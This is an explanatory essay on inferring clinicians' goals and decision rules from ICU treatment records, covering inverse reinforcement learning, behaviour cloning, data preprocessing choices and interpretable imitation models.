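# Inferring people's decision rules and goals from observed choices, with medical treatment as the main case

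## What a record of decisions can and cannot show

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour start with what people did, estimate the rule they were following, and then look for aims that would make that rule sensible. Economists have tried this with workers and shoppers, and machine-learning researchers have tried it with drivers and helicopter pilots. Medicine is an appealing place to try it because hospitals log enormous numbers of treatment decisions, often hour by hour, but the logs contain very little about why anyone made those decisions.

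One example is the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the sequences of actions that earn the most of a chosen reward.) The paper divides each stay into hourly steps, up to the 72nd hour, with 123 variables covering vital signs, laboratory results, background facts and recent treatment. It groups treatments into four options. Clinicians gave nothing in 83% of the hours, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) alone in 12%, fluids alone in 3%, and both in 2%.

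*The Health Gym* (Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues, 2022) presents a synthetic version of a similar dataset, in which each row covers one hour. A row put together from typical values has a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, 106 mL of urine, lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen) at 1.5 mmol/L, little or no extra fluid, and no vasopressor.

A treatment record has no column for the clinician's aim, or for how good the clinician thought the decision was. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, give this as their reason for inferring goals from treatment. Zhang and colleagues looked for clinicians' reasons in the progress notes. They picked 50 patients whose clinicians had departed from the advice of the researchers' algorithm, and read the notes from around those times. The notes contained general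 plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no rationale for any specific action.

The record is missing information as well as aims. The sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record captures only in part, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) puts this difficulty at the core of the field.

Clinicians do, however, record some of what they value in discharge summaries, which contain their judgements of how a stay went. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from these summaries. Grades ranged from 1 (death after a rapid, perhaps avoidable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). The researchers then fitted a reward under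 which better-graded stays score higher. Treatment rules learned from that reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, at about the same mortality as rules learned from outcomes alone.

So the text contains usable material. But a discharge summary is written at the end and covers the whole stay, so it can't show what someone hoped to gain by raising a dose at four in the morning. The five grades also come from the researchers' instructions to the language model, so the resulting reward partly reflects the researchers' own values.

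Zhang and colleagues had no inferred goals, so they wrote three rewards themselves. One was 1 if the patient was alive after 30 days and 0 otherwise. Another penalized each decision by the death rate among similar patients who got the same treatment, and the third increased with the patient's next blood pressure reading. The three rewards mostly led to similar advice, but not for all patients. In one group, with borderline blood pressure and otherwise unalarming readings, clinicians tended to give vasopressors. The blood-pressure reward led to the same advice, while both survival-based rewards led to advice not to treat.

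These clinicians may have been aiming for a particular blood pressure number, or they may have seen something in the patients that is not among the 123 variables. The record alone is not enough to tell which.

### The vocabulary

Both economists and machine-learning researchers model the problem as a Markov decision process. A *state* s summarizes the situation at one moment, here the patient's condition. An *action* a is what the decision-maker does in that state. The *transition model* p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ given the present state and action. "Markov" means the model assumes that earlier history adds nothing to the prediction once the present state and action are known.

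A *policy* π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the recorded decisions. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines it for medicine as the probability of each treatment in each state under current clinical practice, so it usually describes the combined decisions of many clinicians rather than those of any one clinician.

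The *reward* r(s, a) is a number that represents how good the decision-maker considers action a in state s to be at that moment. Papers on medical reinforcement learning often use the word for an outcome that the researchers chose, as in the three rewards above. In the inverse problem, the reward represents the clinician's own judgment and is the unknown to be inferred.

Decisions have consequences later on, so reward at one moment is not enough. The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of the same reward now; at 0.98, which Zhang and colleagues used, it has about 82%. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of present and future rewards, with later ones discounted:

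V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The value of taking a particular action first, and following the policy afterwards, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

Under the second formula, an action with a low immediate reward can still score higher than the alternatives. For example, a drug may have an unpleasant effect now but make a good state more likely an hour later.

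### The softmax choice rule

A perfect decision-maker in this framework almost always has a single best action in each state and takes it every time. In real records, clinicians treat in some cases and wait in others, even when the recorded state is the same. A model that allows only one action per state gives such a record a probability of zero.

The usual repair is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, or the logit model in economics:

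π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), with the sum over all available actions b

Better actions are more likely, and no action has probability zero. The noise scale σ has the same units as value and sets how sharply choices respond to it. With two actions, the better one has a probability of 73% if their values differ by σ and 88% if they differ by 2σ. If their values are equal, each has a probability of 50%. As σ shrinks towards zero, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 100%, and as σ grows, all actions become almost equally likely. For any two actions, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference in their values divided by σ, which lets a researcher work back from observed frequencies to values.

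*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two standard derivations of the exponential. Economists assume that the person always picks the action with the highest value, but that each action's value includes an extra amount at each moment that the observer can't see. If those amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the observer sees actions chosen with softmax probabilities. Machine-learning researchers usually assume instead that the person gets a bonus equal to σ times the entropy of their policy, which measures how random their choices are. The best policy with that bonus is also the softmax.

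In both versions, the person takes into account later choices of the same kind, so the value of a state becomes V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), which is slightly higher than the value of the best single action.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two assumptions give identical behaviour when their noise scales match, so no amount of recorded states and actions could tell them apart. In a hospital, though, the first means that a clinician who departs from the usual treatment had a reason that nobody recorded, while the second means that the clinician had no particular reason. Rawat and Rust find the second hard to justify for people, since it's unclear why anyone would care how random their own decisions are. That seems right for clinicians, but it's a judgement of plausibility that the data can't support.

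### Three purposes that need different things

The simplest purpose of modelling clinicians' decisions is to describe what they do, and the behaviour policy is enough for that. Zhang and colleagues reduced 102,844 hourly decision points to 19 kinds of situation in which similar patients got different treatments. A hospital that wants to know where its doctors disagree could use this result without a theory of what the doctors want.

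In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) want a description of existing behaviour to show how it compares with an ideal, such as how aggressive a clinician seems or how biased the clinician's beliefs are. A table of treatment frequencies can't show this, because the comparison requires an account of what good decisions would be. In their view, a reward alone isn't enough either, since most methods for inferring one assume a nearly perfect decision-maker and so can't represent these imperfections.

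A policy is also enough for reproducing the behaviour. Behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict recorded actions from recorded states, doesn't assume that the actions were good, and it copies bad habits along with good ones. It also depends on conditions staying roughly the same. If a new drug worked twice as fast, clinicians would presumably change when they treat, but a copy of their old rule would keep the old timing.

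The most demanding purpose is to learn what clinicians want, either to serve those aims or to pursue them better than the clinicians do. This requires inferring a reward from their choices. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour offered almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated what car owners cared about and simulated their choices under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could leave most Danes better off while raising more revenue and cutting emissions. A model of buying habits alone could not have supported the claim that most Danes would be better off, because that depends on their preferences.

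Researchers can improve on clinicians' decisions without inferring the clinicians' goals by choosing a goal themselves. Most of the medical work does this, typically choosing survival. The choice is defensible, and it makes the result an improvement by the researchers' standard. Inferring the reward matters when the standard is supposed to be the clinicians' own, or when nobody can write the standard down in full. Even then, many different rewards would be consistent with the clinicians' policy, even if that policy were known perfectly.

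### Where the methods come from

The economic line of work goes back to Rust (1987). *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used ten years of monthly mileage and engine replacement data for 104 buses to estimate how Zurcher weighed the cost of maintenance against the risk of a breakdown, including the lost goodwill of stranded passengers, which was not recorded in any accounts. In a footnote, he called this the "inverse" of the usual problem of finding the best replacement schedule for known costs. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the same kind of question for machine learning, asking what reward an observed optimal behaviour is optimal for. They hoped to use the answer to train machines from skilled demonstrations and to understand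 what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. The two lines of work developed separately, with different vocabularies. A later survey by Rawat and Rust, the same Rust, connects them and shows that they largely share a model but use it for different purposes. Economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to a change in policy, while machine-learning researchers mainly want agents that can do the task.

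### A two-state example

The later calculations use invented numbers and a case small enough to work by hand. A patient's blood pressure is either low (L) or normal (N), and at each step the clinician either treats (T) or waits (W).

| State | Action | Chance that the next state is N | Chance that the next state is L | How often clinicians choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | T | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
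| L | W | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% |
| N | T | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| N | W | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle columns give the transition model, and the last column gives the behaviour policy. The discount factor is 0.9. Treatment doubles the chance of recovery from low pressure. At normal pressure, treatment does not affect what happens next, but clinicians still give it one time in ten.

If the process runs for a long time, pressure is low in only about 12% of steps, so that 10% means nearly half of all treatments go to patients whose pressure is normal. The reward would be four more numbers, one for each row of the table, and the record contains none of them.

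## Turning medical records into states and actions

The two-state example assumes that someone has already defined the states, actions and steps. With real medical records, researchers have to build these from a hospital database's timestamped entries for blood tests, infusions, orders and bills. Their choices affect what a model can learn about the clinicians, sometimes more than the learning method does.

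### The MIMIC databases

Much of this work uses MIMIC, a series of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The first version covered a little over 90 patients, and MIMIC-III, released in 2015, covered more than 40,000 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). The current version of MIMIC-III dates from September 2016 (MIMIC, *Release notes*). The newer MIMIC-IV is still growing. Version 3.1 has 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The team deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values remain.

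Anyone who takes a training course and signs a data agreement can use MIMIC, so research groups can check each other's work. But MIMIC describes practice at only one hospital. The eICU database covers 208 American hospitals, and HiRID, from Bern, has an entry every two minutes.

### Which patients

Most sepsis studies follow a procedure from the AI Clinician, a 2018 project that learned fluid and vasopressor doses from MIMIC-III. Following it, *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes adults whose organ-failure score has risen by at least two points and excludes admissions where clinicians withdrew treatment or nobody recorded whether the patient survived, which leaves 19,418 patients. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) used the AI Clinician's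 code on the same database and ended up with 20,932. To address preprocessing that is often inconsistent and poorly documented, *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) provides a fixed set of 35,239 stays from MIMIC-IV.

Exclusions matter more when the purpose is to infer goals. Clinicians who withdraw treatment have presumably switched their aim from survival to comfort. Excluding admissions in which this happens can make the remaining behaviour easier to explain with a single reward, but it also removes the evidence about when the aim changes.

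Matsson and colleagues also studied rheumatoid arthritis. Because clinical advice is against combining advanced drugs, they excluded visits at which doctors prescribed several of them together, and all later visits by the same patients. A model of the remaining visits will make doctors appear to follow guidelines more closely than they did. Relaxing one exclusion at a time and refitting the model shows how much the conclusions depend on each exclusion.

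### Which time step

The usual time step in sepsis studies is four hours, mostly because they follow the AI Clinician. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. Long steps leave fewer gaps in the measurements and shorten sequences, but clinicians often act on much shorter timescales.

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. When staff raised the insulin after a high glucose reading, the median delay was 14 minutes. Suppose a patient's glucose is normal until a nurse gets a high reading at 4:05 and raises the insulin at 4:19. If the researcher divides the record into four-hour steps starting at midnight, both events fall in the step from 4:00 to 8:00.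 The state for the insulin decision has to come from the previous step, because readings from the same step might already reflect the new dose. The resulting data show insulin going up while glucose is normal, followed by high glucose. A researcher inferring goals from these data would conclude that the nurse acted for no reason and that insulin raises glucose.

Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of such pairs, and it was common even with one-hour steps. They then trained three algorithms, including behaviour cloning, on decisions by a simulated clinician treating virtual diabetes patients. With four-hour steps, all three did worse than the simulated clinician. The simulation used random gaps between decisions, whereas real clinicians tend to act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the effect may be different in hospitals.

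Very short steps can split one treatment decision into many. If each ten minutes counts as a decision, a two-hour infusion becomes twelve decisions, eleven of which repeat the one before. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same stays, which meant excluding every stay too short for an eight-hour step. One-hour and two-hour steps did best with one learning set-up, but the ranking changed with another.

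*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the real gaps between decisions instead of using fixed time steps. In a semi-Markov decision process, the transition model gives both the next state and the time until the next decision, and the discount depends on that time. With γ = 0.9 per hour, a reward after a three-hour gap has a weight of 0.9³, or about 73%. In the paper's experiments with variable gaps, only the semi-Markov algorithms learned the best policy. However, it is hard to tell when a decision took place, because a clinician who checks an infusion and leaves it alone may not record anything. With fixed time steps, leaving it alone would still count as a choice.

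### Which actions

For sepsis, researchers usually sort doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations. One option is to make zero its own level and divide the remaining doses into quartiles. This guarantees a reasonable number of examples at each level of each drug, but the boundaries depend on which patients are in the dataset. Sun and Tang used fixed clinical boundaries, such as 125, 250 and 500 mL of fluid per hour, which stay the same across datasets but can leave some levels nearly empty.

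Coarse groups also hide decisions. Sun and Tang recorded the highest vasopressor dose in each step, so a dose that went up and came down again within four hours looks like a steady high dose. In the arthritis data, the actions are eight classes of drug therapy, so a switch between two drugs of the same class looks like no change. A group may be too coarse if clinicians would never consider its members interchangeable.

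An entry may also show that a treatment was ordered but not whether it was given. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* lists this among the failures that can occur before any learning begins. MIMIC-IV has separate tables for prescriptions, which are requests, and for what staff gave, as recorded by a barcode system. The hospital only introduced that system between 2014 and 2016. Intensive-care infusions have their own table, with start times, end times and rates. An order may not specify an exact dose, as when one patient had a heparin prescription for anything from 1,600 to 3,500 units.

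A drug order is closer to the clinician's decision than the delivered dose is, but only the delivered dose affects the patient. When the records include both, it makes sense to use orders for the policy and delivered doses for the transition model. If a researcher uses orders for both, a drug will appear not to work in cases where it was ordered but never given.

### Which measurements, and what to do about gaps

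Ideally, the state includes everything the clinician used to decide and nothing they couldn't have known. MIMIC-IV helps by storing two times for many measurements, one for when the value applied and another for when staff validated it. Bacterial cultures are harder to handle because laboratories typically report interim results to clinicians, but the database keeps only the final one. The state therefore lacks any interim result that prompted an antibiotic. If a researcher dates the final result to when the sample was taken, the state also includes a result before anyone could have seen it.

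Adding variables to the state makes it less likely that something important is missing, but also makes the model harder to interpret and fit. Some researchers now add text from clinical notes. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) compares states made from structured data alone with states that also include notes, and fits a behaviour-cloning policy to each. Some of the versions with notes separate new text from old.

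Most measurements are missing at most steps, so researchers have to fill the gaps. Carrying the last value forward is close to how a clinician uses an earlier test result, as long as it isn't too old. The AI Clinician's method limits how long each variable can be carried forward, then fills the remaining gaps using data from similar patients. Filling backwards uses values from the future, and filling with averages makes a very sick patient look more typical.

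Filling missing values with zeros can cause serious errors. Matsson and colleagues did this for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. Their table of baseline values includes what is evidently body temperature in Fahrenheit, with a median of 97.7 but a lower quartile of 24.6, which is below freezing. The average of one normal temperature and three zeros is about 24.6, so zeros from unmeasured hours probably got into the averages. Checking each variable's range after filling is enough to catch this error.

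A missing test can also be informative. Clinicians tend to order a lactate test when they are worried about shock, so the lack of one suggests they weren't worried. Filling the gap with a typical value removes that information. To keep it, analysts often add a yes-or-no variable for whether the measurement was taken, and another for how long ago. However, these variables partly reflect local routine and may mean something different at another hospital.

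### How much history

A clinician deciding on a dose knows what happened yesterday. The Markov assumption allows for this only if the researcher puts the relevant history into the state. Matsson and colleagues tested how much history is needed for four kinds of decision:

- whether to order an MRI scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease (1,605 patients)
- which class of drugs to give for rheumatoid arthritis (4,391)
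- fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis (20,932)
- fluid and sedative doses for COPD in intensive care (7,977)

One study compared eight ways of representing a patient's history. Seven were hand-made combinations of the current measurements, the previous action, a summary of the whole past, and one or two earlier steps. The eighth was the full history, used with models that can process sequences. The interpretable models included logistic regression, decision trees and prototype networks, which compare a patient with typical past cases. Two neural networks served as black-box benchmarks.

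They scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no decision, AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case where the clinician acted than to a random case where the clinician didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%.

A model that matches the clinicians' policy exactly can still have an AUROC well below 100%. In the two-state example, 53% of treatments happen at low pressure and 97% of waits at normal pressure. The model ranks 51% of treatment-wait pairs correctly and ties on another 48%, so its AUROC is about 75%. The gap below 100% comes from variation in the clinicians' choices that the state can't predict.

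With more than two actions, the score also depends on how researchers average it. Sun and Tang's model of clinicians' four-hourly decisions scored 81% when all 25 actions counted equally and 95% when the researchers pooled the cases, which gives common actions more weight.

Here are Matsson and colleagues' main results, as AUROC percentages. The last row is a recurrent neural network, and the others are logistic regression.

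| What the state contains | MRI ordering | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | 56.2 | 61.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 |
| Previous action | 53.9 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| Both | 56.8 | 95.6 | 91.3 | 94.0 |
| Summary of the past only | 64.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 91.1 |
| Both, plus summary | 65.3 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Both, plus summary and one earlier step | 65.6 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
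| Both, plus summary and two earlier steps | 65.4 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Full history | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

A simple model can perform nearly as well as a black-box model when given a short summary of the patient's history. The best interpretable model came within one point of the best black-box model on every task, though recurrent decision trees reached only 77.0% on sepsis.

### Why the previous action scores so well

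In arthritis, a model given only the last treatment scores 94.7%, far above one given the patient's current condition. Most decisions continue the existing treatment, so a model can score very well by predicting no change, even if doctors consider the patient's condition carefully at every visit. If doctors continued treatment at nine visits out of ten, a model that always predicted this would be right 90% of the time without having learned anything about why they switch.

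The state should still include the previous action, because doctors have good reasons to continue a drug that works, and a reward inferred from such a state can include a penalty for switching. But when a model relies heavily on the previous action, we can misinterpret habit as a reason to treat, and the overall score won't show this error. It is more informative to test the model on decisions where the treatment changed, on early stages, and on unstable patients.

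Matsson and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into four groups by how fast their NEWS2 score, a standard measure of deterioration, was rising or falling. They compared logistic regression with a prototype network that had the full history. When logistic regression had only the previous action, it scored about 7% lower than the network in the two steadier groups, 10.5% lower in the fastest-improving group and 9.2% lower in the fastest-worsening one. When it also had current measurements and a summary of the past, it scored about 3% lower in all four groups.

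The previous action also predicted the next one poorly early in treatment but well later, when patients may have stabilized. Part of this difference arises because the first step has no earlier dose, and the researchers entered zero for everyone.

A separate analysis for arthritis covered only visits where the treatment changed. Logistic regression mostly predicted the same new treatment as the neural network, but it confused a rarer drug combination with more common ones. A decision tree needed about 30 leaves (end points) to do nearly as well as possible, which is a lot for a person to take in. This analysis tests how well a model predicts which treatment doctors switch to. Testing how well it predicts when they switch requires scoring change against no change at every visit.

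### Why MRI ordering is hard to predict

The MRI scores ranged from 52% to 69% across all the models, and even the neural network with the full history reached only 68%. Matsson and colleagues suggest that practice may differ between institutions and practitioners. If so, even a correct model could score low, as in the two-state example. Missing information is another possible reason, since the state had just six facts about each patient, including age, education and a dementia score. Matsson and colleagues doubt this, because the published diagnostic policy for mild cognitive impairment can be modelled with those variables.

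In their results, logistic regression scored 64.4% when the past was summarized with a sum, against 56.2% with a mean and 55.6% with a maximum. A sum keeps growing from visit to visit, so it roughly tracks the number of visits, which may explain its advantage. The data come from a research study. If its scans partly followed a timetable, the visit number would predict them better than the patient's condition does, and a reward inferred from the scans would reflect the study's schedule more than doctors' judgement.

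### Splitting the data

Researchers should test a model on patients it wasn't trained on. Many people in MIMIC-IV have several stays, so they should split the data by person rather than by stay. A random split by person still puts the same hospital and years in both the training and test sets, so it can't show whether the model learned something general about treatment or only one hospital's practices in one period. To test that, researchers should also hold out whole hospitals and later years.

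MIMIC covers only one hospital, so testing on another requires a second dataset, such as eICU. MIMIC allows only coarse testing by date, because its team shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount to protect privacy. The dataset still gives a three-year window for each patient, such as 2017–2019, so researchers can train on earlier windows and test on later ones.

Training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV could put the same patients in both the training and test sets, because the two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012. They use different patient identifiers, so researchers can't tell which patients appear in both. The MIMIC team therefore released a subset of MIMIC-III that contains only patients who are not in MIMIC-IV.

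## Copying the decision rule directly

Behaviour cloning treats the record as a prediction problem. Each row has a state and the action that a clinician took in it, and the researcher looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. For a model π_θ with adjustable parameters θ and a record of n decisions, the quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood:

ℓ(θ) = log π_θ(a₁ | s₁) + log π_θ(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π_θ(aₙ | sₙ)

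Researchers call the negative of this sum the log loss. It contains no reward or transition model, so cloning needs no assumptions about what clinicians want or how treatments work.

Suppose the record in the two-state example has 100 decisions at low pressure, 80 to treat and 20 to wait. If the model gives treatment a probability p, these decisions contribute 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, which is highest at p = 0.8. Fitting a policy in this example only requires counting how often each choice was made in each state. When the state includes dozens of variables, hardly any two patients share one, so the model has to generalize from similar patients. Researchers choose a type of model, such as a logistic regression, a decision tree or a neural network, and adjust it until its predictions for held-out patients stop improving.

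### Why the probabilities matter

A second, overconfident model puts the probability of treatment at 99%. Both models predict treatment at low pressure and are right 80% of the time, so their accuracy is the same. But the average log loss per decision is 0.50 for the first model and 0.93 for the second, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that always assigns 50%.

The difference matters for inferring goals. Under the softmax choice rule, a choice probability of 80% implies a gap in value between treating and waiting of 1.4σ, while 99% implies 4.6σ, so the overconfident copy would make clinicians seem to care over three times as much about the choice. A copy that always takes the likelier action would show which option the clinicians prefer but not how strongly. It would also treat too rarely, in 11% of steps in the long run compared with the clinicians' 19%.

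A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that clinicians treat in about 70% of the cases where it predicts a 70% chance of treatment. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In the two-state example, a model that gives every patient a 19% chance of treatment would be well calibrated but wouldn't help predict which patients get treated.

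Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, checked both properties on the records of 78 children in Dallas. ECMO is a machine that takes over some of the work of a failing heart or lungs. For each hour, their models first predict whether each of four quantities will change, and then in which direction. Most hours have no change, so they used balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common actions equal weight. They tested each model on one child after training it on the other 77. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables, takes the training examples as input instead of adjusting its parameters to fit them. It had the highest balanced accuracy for all four quantities and a much lower calibration error than boosted decision trees or an ordinary neural network.

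But the Dallas record didn't show when clinicians had intervened, so the researchers inferred it from changes in the data. If a child's arterial oxygen rose by more than 25 mmHg in an hour, they counted that as a clinician's decision to increase it. Staff directly control only one of the four quantities, the concentration of oxygen supplied. The other three are measurements of the child's blood, which can change without any intervention. Some of the models' accuracy may therefore come from predicting the course of the illness rather than clinicians' decisions.

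### How errors build up when the copy acts

A cloned policy is trained on states that patients reached under clinicians' care. Once it makes the decisions, its choices affect which states come next. If it gives a little too much fluid, the patient may end up more overloaded than anyone in the record. The policy has no examples of that state, so it is more likely to make another mistake. If each decision has a 2% chance of leading into unfamiliar states, the chance of entering them within five days of care, at one decision every four hours, is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

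In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much a copied decision rule can lose through its errors. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε per decision in the states that the expert visits, and each decision can earn up to one point. Over H decisions, the expected loss can then grow in proportion to εH², because there are H chances to err and one mistake can lose all the remaining points. At ε = 2%, the expected loss is at most 9.3 points out of 30 over 30 decisions and 36.6 out of 60 over 60, so doubling the number of decisions roughly quadruples the potential loss. They also found a three-state case in which losses do grow this fast.

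This was long the standard argument against cloning, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the log loss can avoid the quadratic growth. They analyzed whole sequences of decisions instead of single ones. The copy and the expert pass through the same states until they first choose differently. The chance that they ever differ is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so it can be estimated from the expert's records alone. The expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by the total reward at stake.

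The bound on this chance depends on the number of recorded sequences and not on their length if three conditions hold. The researcher's class of models must contain the expert's true policy. The model must use the same parameters at every step, so that a longer sequence gives more evidence about one rule instead of adding new rules to learn. The expert must also be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. The number of sequences needed for a given total loss then grows in proportion to H instead of H². This is consistent with the 45% figure, because the 2% would have to shrink as the recorded stays get longer.

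If the expert's choices vary in the same situation, the copy's shortfall can again grow quadratically with sequence length in the worst case. Growth stays linear if no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount, however long the sequence. This roughly means the expert could recover from any one mistake. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall didn't grow with length. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy.

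Hospital data probably fail two of these conditions. Clinicians don't all act alike, and a model that lacks some of what they knew can't represent their true policy. The second failure is serious. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no model in the class matches the true policy, errors can build up again under the log loss, and efficient algorithms can only partly prevent this. Whether a mistake can be corrected depends on the treatment. The next glucose reading will usually reveal a slightly wrong insulin dose in time to adjust it, but a day without a needed antibiotic may do lasting harm.

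None of this matters if the copied rule is never used to make decisions. A researcher who wants to describe clinicians, or to infer a reward from their policy, needs accurate probabilities only in the states that clinicians reach.

### Doing without the expert

The usual remedy for compounding errors is to ask the expert for more guidance. In the DAgger algorithm, the copy acts, the expert says what they would have done in the states it reaches, and the researcher adds these answers to the data and refits. The copy then learns to recover from its own mistakes. Foster and colleagues prove that, when their conditions hold, asking the expert does not improve on log-loss cloning in general. It can help a lot in particular cases, such as when an expert's first action is very hard to predict but the correction for a wrong one is simple.

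Researchers working from past records cannot ask the clinicians what they would do in the states a copied policy would reach. Those states never occurred, and finding them would mean letting an imperfect policy treat patients. Clinicians could instead say how they would treat simulated patients, but their answers would only be as good as the simulator.

*Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) introduces a method meant to work without further input from the expert. A cloned softmax policy gives each action a score f(s, a), and adding the same number to every score in a state doesn't change the policy. The method uses this freedom to model how often each state occurs, making the probability of state s proportional to Σ exp f(s, a), summed over actions. Training minimizes the usual log loss plus a term that raises the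 probability of recorded states relative to states sampled from the model. This is meant to make the copied policy favour actions that keep patients in states like those in the data.

On MIMIC-III, with one decision a day about antibiotics and ventilation, the method's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 69.6% for ordinary cloning. This test only compares predictions with clinicians' held-out decisions. The copy never acts, so its errors cannot build up. In four simulated control tasks where copies did act, the method matched or beat the alternatives, especially when demonstrations were scarce.

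Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, object that the modelled state frequencies may be unrelated to the policy's real ones. In the two-state example, if the scores are the logarithms of the clinicians' action probabilities, the method's formula gives low and normal pressure equal frequencies. Adding ln 7.2 to both scores at normal pressure changes the frequencies to 12% low and 88% normal, the true long-run values, without changing the policy. The model can therefore match the recorded state frequencies perfectly while learning nothing about how its own actions affect later states, because the formula doesn't include the transition probabilities.

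Swamy and colleagues also construct a case in which one parameter controls choices in two states. In this case, even with unlimited data, the extra term makes a copy that already matches the expert less accurate, which ordinary cloning does not do. Jarrett and colleagues had acknowledged that their model links the policy to the states only through shared parameters, and they compare the benefit to learning two related tasks at once. That seems the better explanation of their results. The extra term may help when data are scarce, but it can't replace knowledge of what happens after an unusual decision.

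### Models that a clinician can read

A neural network may copy decisions well but give a clinician no way to check how it reached them. Several groups have built models that are easier to inspect. They mostly tested these models on predicting which visits lead to an MRI scan in a study of Alzheimer's disease and on predicting antibiotic prescriptions in MIMIC-III.

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2021) presents INTERPOLE, which models what the clinician believes. For the MRI task, a belief b gives the probabilities of normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. After each visit, the model updates b using the clinician's presumed, and possibly mistaken, view of how the disease progresses and how reliable the tests are. Each action a has a reference point μ_a among the possible beliefs, and the probability of the action is proportional to exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²). Actions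 whose points are closer to b are therefore more likely, and a larger η increases the difference. The output is a map of the possible beliefs, divided into regions by most likely action, with each patient's path drawn across it.

The researchers simulated a doctor who trusted a test's negative results too much. INTERPOLE correctly found that the doctor declared a patient healthy at about 90% confidence. A method that assumed the doctor had an accurate understanding of the test put the threshold too low, at about 70%. This is an advantage for INTERPOLE, though the simulated doctor also reasoned the way INTERPOLE assumes. Nobody recorded the real doctors' beliefs. Under the model, 6.5% of their patients appeared to get a decisive scan late, and 19% of scans may have been unnecessary. In a survey of nine clinicians, all preferred the belief paths to a raw list of tests and results, and seven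 preferred the map to a reward function.

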